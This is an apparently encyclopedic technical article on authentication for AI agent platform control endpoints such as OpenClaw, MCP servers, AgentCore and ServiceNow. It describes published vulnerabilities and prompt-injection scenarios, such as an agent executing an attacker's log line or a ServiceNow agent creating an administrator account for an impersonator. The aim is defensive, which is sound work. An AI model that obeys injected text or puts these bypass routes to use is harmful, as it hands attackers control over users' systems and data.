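# Authentication and access control for internal control endpoints in AI agent platforms

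## What is an internal control endpoint?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks an action, carries it out through a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result. People usually run agents on an agent platform, which is software that connects the model to chat applications, files and other services, stores its settings, and starts and stops its work. Most messages to a platform give an agent something to do, but a few change the agent itself, for instance by rewriting its instructions or giving it a new tool. A platform's control endpoints include the places where it accepts such changes. Designers call an endpoint internal when they intend only the platform's own components or its administrator to use it.

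One example is OpenClaw, open-source software that people host themselves to link chat applications such as WhatsApp and Telegram with AI agents, according to the tutorial site freeCodeCamp. Suppose the owner of one installation has set shell commands, the typed instructions that can run any program on a computer, to "deny". Two requests then arrive over the same connection. The first asks the agent which files in a folder are the largest, and the agent answers using the other tools the owner has allowed. The second changes one line of the settings, replacing "deny" with a mode that lets commands run. According to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*, changes to tool settings take effect while the server keeps running. The next person to send a message, perhaps a stranger in a group chat, is therefore talking to an agent that can run shell commands.

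### Terms

A *control endpoint* is any address, message, signal or file through which a caller can change what an agent may do, or make it act. The term is broader here than in web programming, where an endpoint is a network address that answers requests. It includes files because a change to a file on disk can give an agent a new tool.

The words "or make it act" extend the definition to functions that start a run without changing any setting. They also make chat a borderline case, because a question to an agent without tools produces only text, while the same question to an agent with a shell can lead it to run programs. In OpenClaw, a chat message can also contain a command that permanently changes the settings, and OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* describes a stricter check for that command than for ordinary chat.

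The *control plane* is the part of a platform that configures, starts and stops agents, separate from the part that carries their ordinary work. The *gateway* is the server process that receives requests for a platform's agents and enforces access rules. An *operator* is a person or program allowed to administer the platform. *Authentication* means establishing who or what is calling, and *authorization* means deciding whether that caller may do what it asks. An authenticated caller may still lack authorization for a particular request.

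A *trust boundary* separates callers that the platform trusts to behave well from those it does not. OpenClaw's *Security* describes one trust boundary per gateway, so all operators of a gateway are on the same side of it. *Loopback* is the network address (127.0.0.1 or "localhost") that programs on the same machine use to communicate with each other. A server that listens only on loopback receives no direct connections from other machines.

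### OpenClaw in outline

OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single long-running gateway process on each machine that holds the connections to the chat services. The other components connect to the gateway over a WebSocket, a network connection that stays open so both ends can send data at any time. By default, the gateway listens on loopback at port 18789.

Each component declares a role when it connects. Operator clients administer the platform. They include the command-line program, a web interface, a macOS application and automation scripts. Nodes are devices, such as phones and Macs, that give the agent access to a camera, a screen, a location or a place to run commands. A node reports what it can do, but the gateway treats this as an unverified claim and applies its own lists of permitted commands.

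Operator clients and nodes both normally present a device identity. A new device needs approval, which OpenClaw calls pairing. The gateway then issues it a token for later connections. A direct loopback connection can be approved automatically, but the gateway's ordinary authentication still applies.

Pairing lets the gateway act on other computers. Once a Mac has joined as a node, the gateway can run system commands on it, which OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes as "remote code execution on that Mac". Agents can reach the gateway more directly than paired devices can, because tools running inside the gateway process send requests to its router without opening a WebSocket. OpenClaw still enforces its limits on individual methods for these requests.

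### What control functions change

The gateway's interface has well over a hundred methods. Many only return information, such as a health report, a list of sessions or a usage bill. The methods that matter here make changes, and they differ in what they change.

**Settings and system prompts.** Several methods change the configuration, either by replacing it or by merging in a fragment. Another writes the files that contain an agent's standing instructions. These instructions form part of the system prompt, the text that a platform gives the model ahead of any user's message. A rewritten prompt can redirect every tool the agent already has, though it grants no new ones.

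**Tools, plugins and skills.** A skill is a folder of instructions for the model, sometimes with programs attached. A plugin is code that runs inside the gateway process, and OpenClaw tells operators to treat plugins as trusted code. Installing a plugin or skill can do harm before any agent uses it, because plugin installation runs code and one form of skill installation runs an installer on the gateway's machine.

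**Permission and approval modes.** OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* defines four settings for a session:

- "read-only" denies shell commands.
- "guarded" puts commands outside an approved list before a human.
- "workspace" has a language model review them, with a human as fallback.
- "full" removes both the reviewer and the limits on file access.

OpenClaw also has two families of approval methods whose names differ by one letter. One handles individual pending commands. The other is far more powerful because it changes the policy that decides which commands need approval.

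Other platforms have the same kind of switch. Anthropic lets developers who build on its agent software change the permission mode during a session. If the main agent runs in the mode that bypasses approval prompts, all its subagents (helper agents it starts) inherit that mode, and the developer cannot override it for individual subagents. At Docker, the container-software company, the web request that creates an agent session can also set the session's safety policy, and agents that the session delegates work to inherit the active mode.

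**Schedules, wake-ups and webhooks** start agent runs. An OpenClaw operator can add a timed job, or wake an agent by injecting text into its next turn. A timed job keeps running after the conversation that created it ends, so a caller with a few seconds of access can create one that runs for months.

**Agent creation.** Each OpenClaw agent can have its own tool policy and its own sandbox, which limits what its tools can access. A caller who may create and configure agents can therefore create one with looser restrictions instead of loosening those of an existing agent.

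**Restart, stop and update.** Stopping an agent is often only a nuisance, but some settings, including the network address the gateway listens on and its authentication mode, take effect only at a restart. If an operator has turned automatic restarts off, a caller who can trigger one manually controls when changes to those settings take effect. OpenClaw's update function goes further and replaces the installed software.

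### How control requests arrive

The same kind of change can reach a platform by different routes, and the route determines what information the platform can use to evaluate the caller.

| Route | Example | What the platform can examine |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP route (an ordinary web request) | Creating a Docker session with a chosen safety policy | The credential sent with that request |
| WebSocket call | Changing OpenClaw's settings | The identity presented when the connection opened, then the method |
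| Webhook | An outside event wakes an OpenClaw agent | A secret shared with the outside service |
| Operating-system signal | SIGUSR1 restarts OpenClaw's gateway | Very little: the operating system decides who may send it |
| Watched file | A changed skill file alters an agent's skills | The file's contents, but not reliably its author |
| Protocol notice | An MCP server announces that its tool list has changed | Which server sent it, and whether the client had asked |

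A webhook is an address that an outside service calls when something happens there, such as an email arriving. OpenClaw's *Webhooks* requires a secret token for such calls to the gateway.

SIGUSR1 is one of the signals that Unix-like systems leave for each program to interpret, and it cannot carry a password. Access control comes mostly from the operating system, which lets an ordinary process signal only processes under its own user account. When OpenClaw receives SIGUSR1, it restarts the gateway in place if the operator has left restart commands enabled.

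Files are an easily overlooked way to control an agent platform. OpenClaw watches its skill folders and picks up an edited skill file at the agent's next turn. It also watches the main settings file and rejects edits that fail validation. Validation checks that the file is well-formed but not who wrote it, so a program with permission to write to the file has much the same power as an operator who calls the settings method over an authenticated connection. OpenClaw therefore advises operators to restrict who can modify skill folders.

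The last row of the table involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 to give AI applications a common way to obtain tools. The protocol's *Architecture overview* defines a *host* as the AI application, such as a code editor, and a *server* as a local or remote program that offers tools, data and prompt templates. The host runs a separate *client* for each server it connects to, and collects the servers' tool lists into one registry from which the model chooses. MCP does not itself enforce user consent or tool safety. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the specification leaves those to the people who build hosts, clients and servers.

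An MCP server can change its tools during a session. In an example in the project's Python documentation, Model Context Protocol developers define a tool whose only job is to add a second tool, for writing reports, and notify clients. A client that receives the notice requests the tool list again and finds the new tool. An ordinary tool call has thus widened what the agent can do, without anyone changing a setting. In the version that Model Context Protocol (2026) released in July 2026, clients must opt in to such notices, and Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids servers to send kinds of notice that a client has not requested. These rules do not cover whether a client should accept the change. The effect also varies by client. In a forum thread titled *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, users of the code editor Cursor discussed how the model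 never sees tools added since the session began if the client drops the notice.

### What "internal" means

An endpoint is called internal because its designer intended it to be, but who can actually reach it depends on how the software is installed. The same code can be internal on one machine and open to a network on another. In a regular installation, OpenClaw's gateway listens on loopback. Its container images, ready-made packages for running it on servers, listen more widely by default, and OpenClaw tells operators to pair that exposure with authentication. The hosting company E2B instructs customers to have the gateway listen on every network interface, because its traffic forwarding requires it, and to set an access token. Neither arrangement is a mistake, but both depend on a credential to protect functions that a laptop user would call internal, whereas on a laptop the network address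 would help protect them.

Leaving a function out of the documentation or menus does not make it internal. When a client connects, OpenClaw's gateway sends it a list of available methods, but the developers deliberately omit some that still work if called. One of these creates a setup code for pairing a phone. It is protected because only callers with the highest level of operator permission can use it.

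OpenClaw reserves a connection path for internal control-plane calls, such as updates to a subagent's session. A trusted backend program using this path over direct loopback may skip the device identity that other clients present, but it must still authenticate with the gateway's shared token or password.

### Why an agent raises the stakes

In a conventional web service, a call that changes a setting usually does nothing else. In an agent platform, the agent then chooses its own actions within what the new setting permits and carries them out with its own credentials. The caller does not have to plan those actions or stay connected while they happen.

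One person can loosen a setting and another can profit from it. Agents read web pages, tickets and emails, and they do not reliably tell information from instructions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an agent that manages servers and reads a log line written by an attacker. The agent can treat that line as a command and execute it with its own credentials. An attacker gains little if the agent can only read logs, but the same line becomes dangerous once a control call has given the agent a shell. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a single injected instruction can make any agent with unrestrained shell access leak data.

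Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing authorization software can miss harmful sequences of actions because it judges one request at a time. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential record and separate permission to send messages outside the company. The software allows each step, even though together they leak the record. A control call that adds the second permission may look harmless to anyone who has forgotten that the agent already has the first.

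These arguments are based on design. Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates, and Tallam tested the core of a policy engine but did not fully evaluate it on live agents. The US National Security Agency takes a similar view in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). It still considers authentication and authorization necessary, but holds that agentic systems bring risks that established defences do not adequately address.

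The damage a single call can do depends on what the agent can access. If an agent has no stored credentials and runs in a sandbox without network access, an intruder who enables its shell gains little. On a gateway with a paired Mac and a logged-in email account, the same change can let the intruder reach the Mac and email everyone in the address book.

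## How does a platform know who is calling?

A gateway receives only data from a caller, so it authenticates the caller by asking for data that only the right caller could have produced. This may be a secret, a signature made with a key that never leaves the caller's device, a token from a third party, or confirmation from another server that has already checked the caller. Each method leaves something unproved, so platforms often combine them.

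### Shared tokens and passwords

The simplest method uses one shared secret. An operator stores it in the gateway's settings and copies it to each client. The client sends the secret when it connects, and the gateway compares it with the stored copy. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* describes two forms of secret, a token and a password, and the operator sets the mode to choose which one the gateway checks.

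Such a secret is a *bearer token*, a string that gives access to whoever presents it. A match proves that the caller has the string, but not who the caller is or how they got it. The owner's laptop, an automation script and a thief who found the token in an old backup all send the same string. If five people share a token, the operator cannot revoke one person's access without changing the token for everyone, and cannot tell from a log which of them made a change. An attacker may also guess a weak password, though rate limits can slow this.

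Another weakness of the method is that the client sends the secret every time it connects, even to the wrong server. OpenClaw supports TLS, the encryption used for secure websites, and lets a client store the fingerprint of the gateway's certificate in advance so it can detect an impostor with a different certificate. This check, called pinning, authenticates the gateway to the client but does not verify the client's identity.

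### Device keys and OpenClaw's handshake

A device with a key pair can prove its identity without sending a secret. It keeps a private key and gives out the matching public key. The server sends the device a nonce, a random value used only once, and the device signs it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. An attacker who records the exchange can't reuse it later, because the next connection gets a different nonce.

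When an OpenClaw gateway uses a shared secret, a first connection from a new laptop goes roughly as follows:

1. The laptop opens a WebSocket, and the gateway sends a challenge containing a nonce and the current time.
2. The laptop replies with a connection request, which must be its first message. The request states the role and scopes (named permissions) it wants. It also carries the shared secret, the device's ID and public key, and a signature.
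3. The gateway checks the secret and the device's proof. It rejects a missing or incorrect nonce, an invalid signature, a signing time too far from its own clock, and a device ID that does not match the fingerprint of the public key.
4. The gateway checks whether the device has approval for the role it requested. If not, it requires pairing.
5. Once the device has approval, the gateway replies with the role and scopes it has granted. It also issues a device token for later connections.

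The signature covers the nonce, device, client, role, scopes and token, and the newest format adds the platform and device type. Someone who intercepted the request could not change it to ask for a more powerful role, because the signature would no longer match.

The signature proves that the caller holds a particular private key at that moment. A stranger can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, so the signature alone cannot establish that the device should have access. Pairing therefore requires someone to approve the device once. Even then, the gateway cannot identify who is holding an approved phone or detect whether malware on it is using the key.

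The automatic approval for direct loopback connections does not cover a program on the same machine that connects through the machine's local-network address. Such a program counts as remote and needs approval. A phone can join with a setup code, often shown as a QR code. According to OpenClaw, the phone receives one token for its work as a node and a second, limited operator token. The operator token lets the phone read and write, answer approval requests and read the credentials for voice features, but not approve other devices or administer the gateway.

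Device tokens solve part of the problem with a shared secret, because an operator can revoke a lost phone's token without affecting other devices. In OpenClaw, a device without administrator permission can manage only its own operator token, and it cannot replace a token that has broader permissions than its current session. When the gateway replaces a token, it returns the new one only to a device that has already authenticated with the old one. If a shared token fails, clients automatically retry with a stored device token only over loopback or an encrypted connection with a pinned certificate.

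An operator connection may leave out the device identity only if it comes from the web interface behind a trusted proxy (a method covered below) or from one of the gateway's own backend helpers over a reserved loopback path. OpenClaw exempts the helpers because outdated pairing records could otherwise block the gateway's internal work. To get the exemption, a helper must identify itself by a reserved client name. Any program could put that name in its request, so OpenClaw relies on the shared secret and the loopback requirement to keep other programs out.

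Other connections without a device identity may get through if the operator has set up a trusted path for them, but the gateway then clears the scopes they requested. *GHSA-rqpp-rjj8-7wv8*, the security company Averlon's page on an OpenClaw advisory, reports that versions up to 2026.3.11 let some backend connections keep the scopes they had declared for themselves, including administrator access. These callers had presented a valid shared secret, but nothing tied the permissions they claimed to a device or a trusted path. Version 2026.3.12 fixed the flaw.

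### OAuth tokens for one named server

Pairing suits a gateway whose operator also controls the clients. But MCP clients often connect to servers that other companies run, and a user should not have to give each of them a password. MCP therefore uses OAuth, a family of standards in which a separate *authorization server* asks the user for consent and then issues a token for a particular use.

*Authorization*, part of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, describes how a client gets an access token. The client first sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and points to a document that names its authorization server. The client identifies itself to that authorization server and opens a browser window where the user can approve the request. The authorization server sends a short-lived code back through the browser, and the client exchanges the code for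 an access token.

Three details protect this exchange:

- **The client names the MCP server** it wants a token for, both when it asks for approval and when it exchanges the code. The resulting token should work only at that server, which OAuth calls the token's *audience*.
- **The client proves that it started the exchange.** It creates a secret at the beginning, sends only a value derived from it, and reveals the secret when it redeems the code. A thief who steals the code alone cannot redeem it. The technique is called PKCE, and clients must refuse to continue if the authorization server does not support it.
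- **The client checks who sent the code.** If the response names its issuer, the client compares that name with the authorization server it originally chose. This prevents a malicious authorization server from tricking the client into handing over a code that an honest one issued.

From then on, the client sends the token in a header with every HTTP request, never in the web address. The MCP server must check each time that the token is valid and that the issuer meant it for that server. It returns a 401 error if the token is invalid or expired, and it should return a 403 if the token is valid but lacks a required permission. The client can then ask the user for that permission.

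A valid token proves that an authorization server the MCP server relies on granted this access, but not that the program presenting the token is the one that received it, because these access tokens are still bearer tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests with a stolen token look legitimate, and recommends short-lived access tokens to limit how long a thief can use one. The audience restriction also depends on the authorization server, since some do not support the feature even though clients must always name the MCP server.

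A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server must not forward the client's token to another service. To call a calendar service, for example, it must obtain a separate token. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that the calendar service could mistake a forwarded token for the server's own, or assume that the server had already validated it. The calendar service's logs could also attribute the request to the wrong caller.

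The July 2026 revision also tightened the rules for clients that use several authorization servers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP, a client may use its own credentials only with the authorization server that issued them.

Authorization is optional for MCP servers under the specification. A server that supports it and communicates over HTTP should follow the specification's authorization rules. A local server that exchanges data with its client through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, such as from variables that the user sets before starting it.

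### Mutual TLS and workload identity

A program that calls the platform with no person present to approve the request in a browser can identify itself with *mutual TLS*. In ordinary TLS only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The server then checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate. This shows that the caller holds a key the authority has certified under a particular name.

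A *workload identity* applies the same idea to running programs in general. The platform that runs the program gives it a name and credentials, so nobody has to paste a secret into its settings. Neither method shows whom the program is acting for. An agent that has followed an attacker's instructions in a web page still has valid credentials and will pass the check.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service for running agents on Amazon's cloud (AWS), hosts agents in a component called Runtime. A runtime's address is a control endpoint because calling it makes the agent act. According to AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth*, callers must by default sign their requests with AWS credentials, using a scheme called SigV4. The secret key stays with the caller. AWS uses the signature to determine which AWS identity is calling, then checks that this identity has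 permission to invoke the runtime.

An operator can configure a runtime to accept JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) instead. A JWT is a signed token that contains statements, called claims, about its holder and intended use. AWS checks the token's issuer, signature and expiry. The operator can also list the audiences, client programs and scopes to accept, or require other claims. If the operator lists both audiences and clients, a token must match both.

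An AgentCore runtime can accept signed requests or JWTs, but not both. When the runtime uses JWTs, AWS rejects anonymous requests before evaluating any access policy, according to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

The signed-request method identifies the calling program, but an agent may also need the identity of the user the program is serving, for example to open that user's files. The program can send a user ID in a separate header. AWS does not verify that ID and warns that a caller who can choose it freely could impersonate another user. It therefore requires an additional permission to send the header and tells developers to derive the ID from the user's authenticated login. For production systems that already have a login provider, AWS recommends JWTs, which prove the user's identity cryptographically.

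Operators can also put AgentCore Gateway in front of a runtime and refuse calls that bypass it. If the runtime uses signed requests, they write a policy that allows the gateway's AWS role and denies every other identity. Anyone who can assume that role can call the runtime as the gateway, so the restriction is only as strong as the controls on the role.

AgentCore Gateway can require JWTs or check a caller's AWS permissions. AWS's *Set up inbound authorization for your gateway* describes a third mode, "authenticate only", in which the gateway verifies the signature and forwards the request regardless of the caller's permissions, so something behind the gateway has to decide what the caller may do. A fourth mode performs no check. AWS also allows the gateway to forward a user's token unchanged to a runtime, a practice MCP forbids for its servers. AWS offers this for testing and for moving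 existing runtimes behind a gateway, but for production it recommends exchanging the token for a new one issued for the runtime.

### Identity from a trusted proxy

A company may want to use its existing login system for its agents. It can put a proxy, a server that relays requests, in front of the gateway to handle logins. The proxy adds the user's name to each request in a header. The gateway does not see a password or login token and relies on the proxy to identify the user.

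OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* describes two main checks on the user identity that a proxy sends in a request header. The request must come from a network address that the operator has listed as a trusted proxy, and the header must contain a user name. The operator can also list the permitted users, but if that list is empty, everyone who can log in at the proxy gets through. The web interface can then connect without device pairing, so the proxy's login rules effectively control access.

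These checks show that the request came from the proxy's address, but not that the proxy authenticated anyone. If the proxy forwards a user-name header from the caller instead of overwriting it, the caller can choose an identity. A route around the proxy is also dangerous, and OpenClaw advises against using this mode if such a route exists. Its built-in security audit reports a critical finding whenever the mode is on, even in a correct installation, as a reminder of how much depends on the proxy.

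By default, the gateway rejects proxy identity headers that arrive over loopback, because any program on the machine could send them. An operator who runs the proxy on the same machine can allow them, and OpenClaw then suggests requiring an extra header that only the proxy adds. Some proxies can put a signed statement of the user's identity in that extra header, but the OpenClaw setting checks only that the header is present and does not verify the signature.

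OpenClaw can similarly accept identities from Tailscale, a service that joins a user's or company's machines into a private network. Tailscale can add identity headers to the requests it relays to the gateway.

### Signed webhooks

A webhook comes from an outside service, which usually cannot complete a login or take part in a challenge. The service can still sign each message. Suppose a support-ticket system wakes an agent whenever a customer opens a ticket. The operator has given the ticket system and the gateway the same long random key. For each message, the ticket system calculates:

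tag = HMAC(key, timestamp + body)

HMAC combines a secret key with a message to produce a short tag. With the common hash function SHA-256, the tag is 32 bytes long. Changing any part of the message changes the tag, and nobody can feasibly calculate the right tag without the key. The ticket system sends the timestamp, the body and the tag, but never the key.

Say the message leaves at 12:00:00. The gateway then does four things:

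1. **It recalculates the tag** from the timestamp and the exact bytes of the body. If it parsed the body and wrote it out again first, a change in spacing could make a genuine message fail.
2. **It compares the two tags in constant time.** An ordinary comparison stops at the first wrong byte, so a slightly slower rejection can reveal that one more byte was right. An attacker who could measure the difference would need at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses to forge a tag, plus repeats to average out network noise. Without that leak there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. A constant-time comparison examines every byte regardless.
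3. **It checks the time.** With a five-minute window, it rejects a message whose timestamp is more than five minutes from its own clock.
4. **It rejects replays** by remembering the tags it has accepted and refusing any it sees again.

If an eavesdropper copies the message and resends it at 12:01, the copy has a correct tag and a recent timestamp, so the gateway can reject it only by checking its record of earlier tags. If the eavesdropper resends the message at 12:06, it fails the time check. If the eavesdropper also changes the timestamp to 12:06, the tag no longer matches.

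The time window also means the gateway only has to store each tag until five minutes after the message's timestamp. That can be ten minutes after the message arrives, because a sender whose clock runs fast may produce timestamps up to five minutes ahead. If several gateway processes receive webhooks, they need to share the stored tags, or each could accept the same message once.

If the timestamp can vary in length, joining it directly to the body is ambiguous, because a digit could move from one to the other without changing the signed text. A fixed length or a separator prevents this. Repeated messages can also cause problems. Services often resend a message when they receive no reply, and the resent message may have a new timestamp and therefore a new tag. An event number in the body lets the gateway recognise the repeat and avoid waking the agent twice.

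A valid tag proves that someone with the key produced this exact message at about the stated time. A plain secret token, which OpenClaw requires on its webhooks, is weaker because it is sent with the request and does not depend on the body. Neither method shows that the customer's text is safe, so the ticket system will correctly sign a ticket containing malicious instructions, and the agent will read them.

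### Checks that prove nothing

A platform can ask for a credential and still fail to establish who is calling. OpenClaw, MCP servers and ServiceNow offer examples of different mistakes.

In OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.1, the gateway could skip the device identity check if a connection request contained any non-empty token, without first confirming that the token was correct. According to OSV's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, this mattered when the gateway accepted a connection based on the client's Tailscale identity, because it then never validated the shared secret. A client could therefore connect without pairing a device and, depending on the version and settings, gain operator access.

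Tailscale identified members of the private network, and pairing was meant to decide which devices could control the gateway. Each method worked on its own, but in CVE-2026-28472 the gateway dropped the pairing requirement when it received a token, without checking that the token was valid. Version 2026.2.2 skips the device check only after validating the shared token or password.

The attacker still had to reach the gateway, and OSV notes that an installation open only to trusted users would typically have no such attacker. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, credits Petr Simecek with reporting the flaw. It includes a March 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no exploitation.

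**Treating a session identifier as a credential.** Many servers give a caller an identifier to connect its later requests to earlier ones. The identifier shows which stored data a request refers to, but not who sent the request. MCP's July 2026 version has no protocol-level sessions, but a server may still issue a handle for data it needs to keep, such as a shopping cart or the state of a workflow. The client sends the handle back as an ordinary tool argument, so the handle may also appear in logs or in the text the model reads.

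If the server checks only the handle, anyone who obtains or guesses it can act on another user's data. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing each handle with a user ID taken from the verified access token, so that a stolen handle fails when a different user presents it.

Servers that run older MCP versions can have the same problem with session IDs. *MCP Session ID as Authentication*, by Bright Security, a company that sells security testing, recommends checking on every request that the caller created the session. It also recommends ending the session when the user logs out or the underlying token expires.

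**Accepting a shared secret and an email address as proof of identity**  
ServiceNow sells software that companies use for internal work such as IT support. Its Virtual Agent API lets outside chat applications pass messages to ServiceNow's chatbot. AppOmni, a security company that sells a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents, reported finding two faults in the connections ServiceNow added when it extended this API to AI agents.

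The first fault was that every customer's installation used the same secret for these connections. Anyone who learned it could pose as an authorized chat application at any company where the connections were active. The second fault was that ServiceNow matched a chat user to an employee's account by an email address the caller supplied, without requiring a second proof such as a code from the employee's phone. A stranger with the secret could therefore act as any employee whose email address they knew.

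Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, used this to impersonate an administrator and have an AI agent create a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before making changes, but Costello could confirm them himself because ServiceNow treated his replies as the administrator's.

ServiceNow's advisory, as quoted in The Hacker News (2026), confirms that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that person was entitled to do. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same description. The explanation involving the shared secret and the email address comes from AppOmni. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, which fits the agent's excessive power better than it fits the failed identity check.

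AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on its hosted installations a week later. ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the agent Costello had used. Customers who host the software themselves needed to install updated versions. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

AppOmni also advises customers to require a second proof of identity whenever a chat application links a user to a ServiceNow account. It warns that changing the account-linking setting is not enough, because a separate script performs the linking. Unless that script requests and verifies the second proof, an email address will still be enough to link the account.

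## Why are some control functions reachable without authentication?

In the OpenClaw and ServiceNow flaws, a check ran but accepted the wrong evidence. On other platforms, a stranger could call a control function without presenting any evidence. Some developers had shipped the software with authentication off, or had written a check that approved everyone when no token existed. Others had protected most routes but forgotten a few, or had deliberately opened a route but let callers send it more than they should. A repair that closes one of these gaps may not close another.

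### Authentication off by default

A default is the setting that applies when the operator changes nothing. A *secure default* keeps unauthorized users out. An insecure default affects everyone who follows only the quick-start instructions.

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running teams of agents, included an older web server with two control routes. One returned information about the agents, and the other ran the workflow the operator had written in a settings file. OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-44338, explains that neither route required a credential because one line of the server's code turned authentication off and another left the token empty. Both routes called a checking function, but it approved every request while authentication was off. When an operator started this server directly, it listened on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network interface of the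 machine, so any computer that could reach the port could call it.

The route required a message but ignored its content, so a stranger could not choose what the agents did. They could only run the owner's workflow, as often as they liked, and read the result. Repeated runs would still use up the owner's model budget, and a workflow that sends emails would send them again each time.

OSV lists 4.6.34 as the fixed version, but the same default existed elsewhere in the package. PraisonAI can also generate a server for deploying agents. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026), the generator left authentication off unless the operator asked for it, and gave no warning. In the version the reporter tested, the generator's default address was loopback, but the project's sample settings recommended listening on all interfaces with authentication off. The generated server also passed the caller's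 input to the agents, so a stranger could direct them as well as start them. OSV lists the generator as fixed in 4.6.40, six releases after the first fix.

PraisonAI already had a newer, safer command for serving agents, which listens on loopback and accepts an API key, but the package still included the older server.

Ruflo coordinates groups of agents that run in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents reach their tools through a server called the MCP bridge. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*, there are 233 tools, including ones for shell commands, databases, agent management and stored memory. Operators can start Ruflo with Docker Compose, which launches several containers from one settings file. Before version 3.16.3, the settings file that came with Ruflo exposed the bridge on all network interfaces, and the bridge did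 not authenticate callers.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), the official record of the flaw, a caller could open a shell in the bridge's container, read the keys for the model providers, and plant entries in the store the agents learn from. Those entries could affect the agents' answers long after the intrusion. Nothing in Ruflo itself blocked outside callers, though a firewall in front of the machine might have.

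Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw. The Hacker News reports that the maintainer, Reuven Cohen, released a fix within 24 hours of the report on June 30, 2026. The bridge now listens only on loopback by default, a server-side setting controls the shell tool, and the database that stores conversations requires a login. These changes limit who can reach the bridge and what a caller can do through it, but none of them is a credential on the bridge itself. An operator who opens the port to a network again should put a credential check in front of it. The update cannot undo an earlier intrusion, so operators of exposed installations need to replace their keys and search the memory store for planted entries.

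Bifrost relays requests from a company's applications to more than 20 model providers and can connect models to MCP servers. To register a local MCP server, a user gives Bifrost the command that starts it. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) explains that Bifrost ran this command before checking whether it belonged to an MCP server. Authentication for Bifrost's management functions was off by default, so anyone who could reach them could run commands on the server and take the stored provider keys (CVE-2026-90898).

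The exposure depended on the package. The ordinary Bifrost program listens on loopback. The official Docker image listens on all interfaces, so other machines can reach it if the operator publishes the port. Both have the same authentication default.

JFrog, a company that sells software security products, found that an unauthenticated caller could register a Bifrost plugin by giving a web address, from which Bifrost would download the code. *Bifrost is vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution* (JFrog, 2026) describes how this code ran inside the server on builds that support custom plugins. Version 2.0.0 began to refuse such plugins from callers who had got in only because authentication was off. It did not change the default authentication setting or close MCP registration, so a stranger could still run commands on a server running 2.0.0. Version 2.1.0 refuses to register a local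 MCP server for a caller who has not authenticated.

### Checks that fail open

A check *fails open* if it allows a request when something the check needs is missing, misconfigured or broken. It *fails closed* if it refuses. For a server that compares a caller's token with a stored one, the two designs differ in only one situation:

| Stored token | Caller's token | Check that fails open | Check that fails closed |
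|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Correct | Allows | Allows |
| Present | Wrong or missing | Refuses | Refuses |
| Missing | Anything | Allows | Refuses |

This makes the mistake hard to notice. The server rejects wrong tokens when a developer has set one, and everything appears to work when they haven't. The fault appears only if someone tests whether a stranger can get in while no token is set.

PraisonAI's call server, which is separate from the older web server, had this fault. OSV's *CVE-2026-47396* (2026) describes a single function that checked the token for every sensitive route. The operator was supposed to supply the token in an environment variable, a named value that a program reads from the system around it. If the operator had not set the variable, the function approved the request. Anyone who could reach the server, which listened on all network interfaces, could then list the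 agents, read their instructions, run them or remove them.

PraisonAI's developers sensibly sent every sensitive route through the same check, but this meant that one missing value opened all of them. Wiz, a company that sells cloud security, identifies the fail-open design as the root cause in its database entry *CVE-2026-47396*. PraisonAI fixed the flaw in release 4.6.40, which also repaired its server generator.

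The generator's code shows that the two designs differ only slightly. The function it wrote approved every request if authentication was switched off, and otherwise compared the caller's token with the stored one. If an operator had switched authentication on but forgotten to set a token, the comparison would have failed for every caller, and the server would have rejected every request until the operator noticed.

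MCP Connect lets programs reach local MCP servers over the web. Like Bifrost, it starts a program that the caller names. GitLab's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026) reports that MCP Connect skipped authentication when the operator had set neither of two token variables, as in a new installation. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28779* says that it logged a warning about the missing token and then served requests normally. People seldom read the log of a program that appears to work, so an operator could miss the warning until after an attack.

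Telnyx, a communications company, made an MCP server that lets agents use its services. According to *CVE-2026-81098* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, the server read authentication headers in a mode that produced no error when they were missing. It then forwarded the request to Telnyx with its own stored keys. A caller with no credentials therefore acted with the server's credentials, and Telnyx received what looked like a properly authenticated request.

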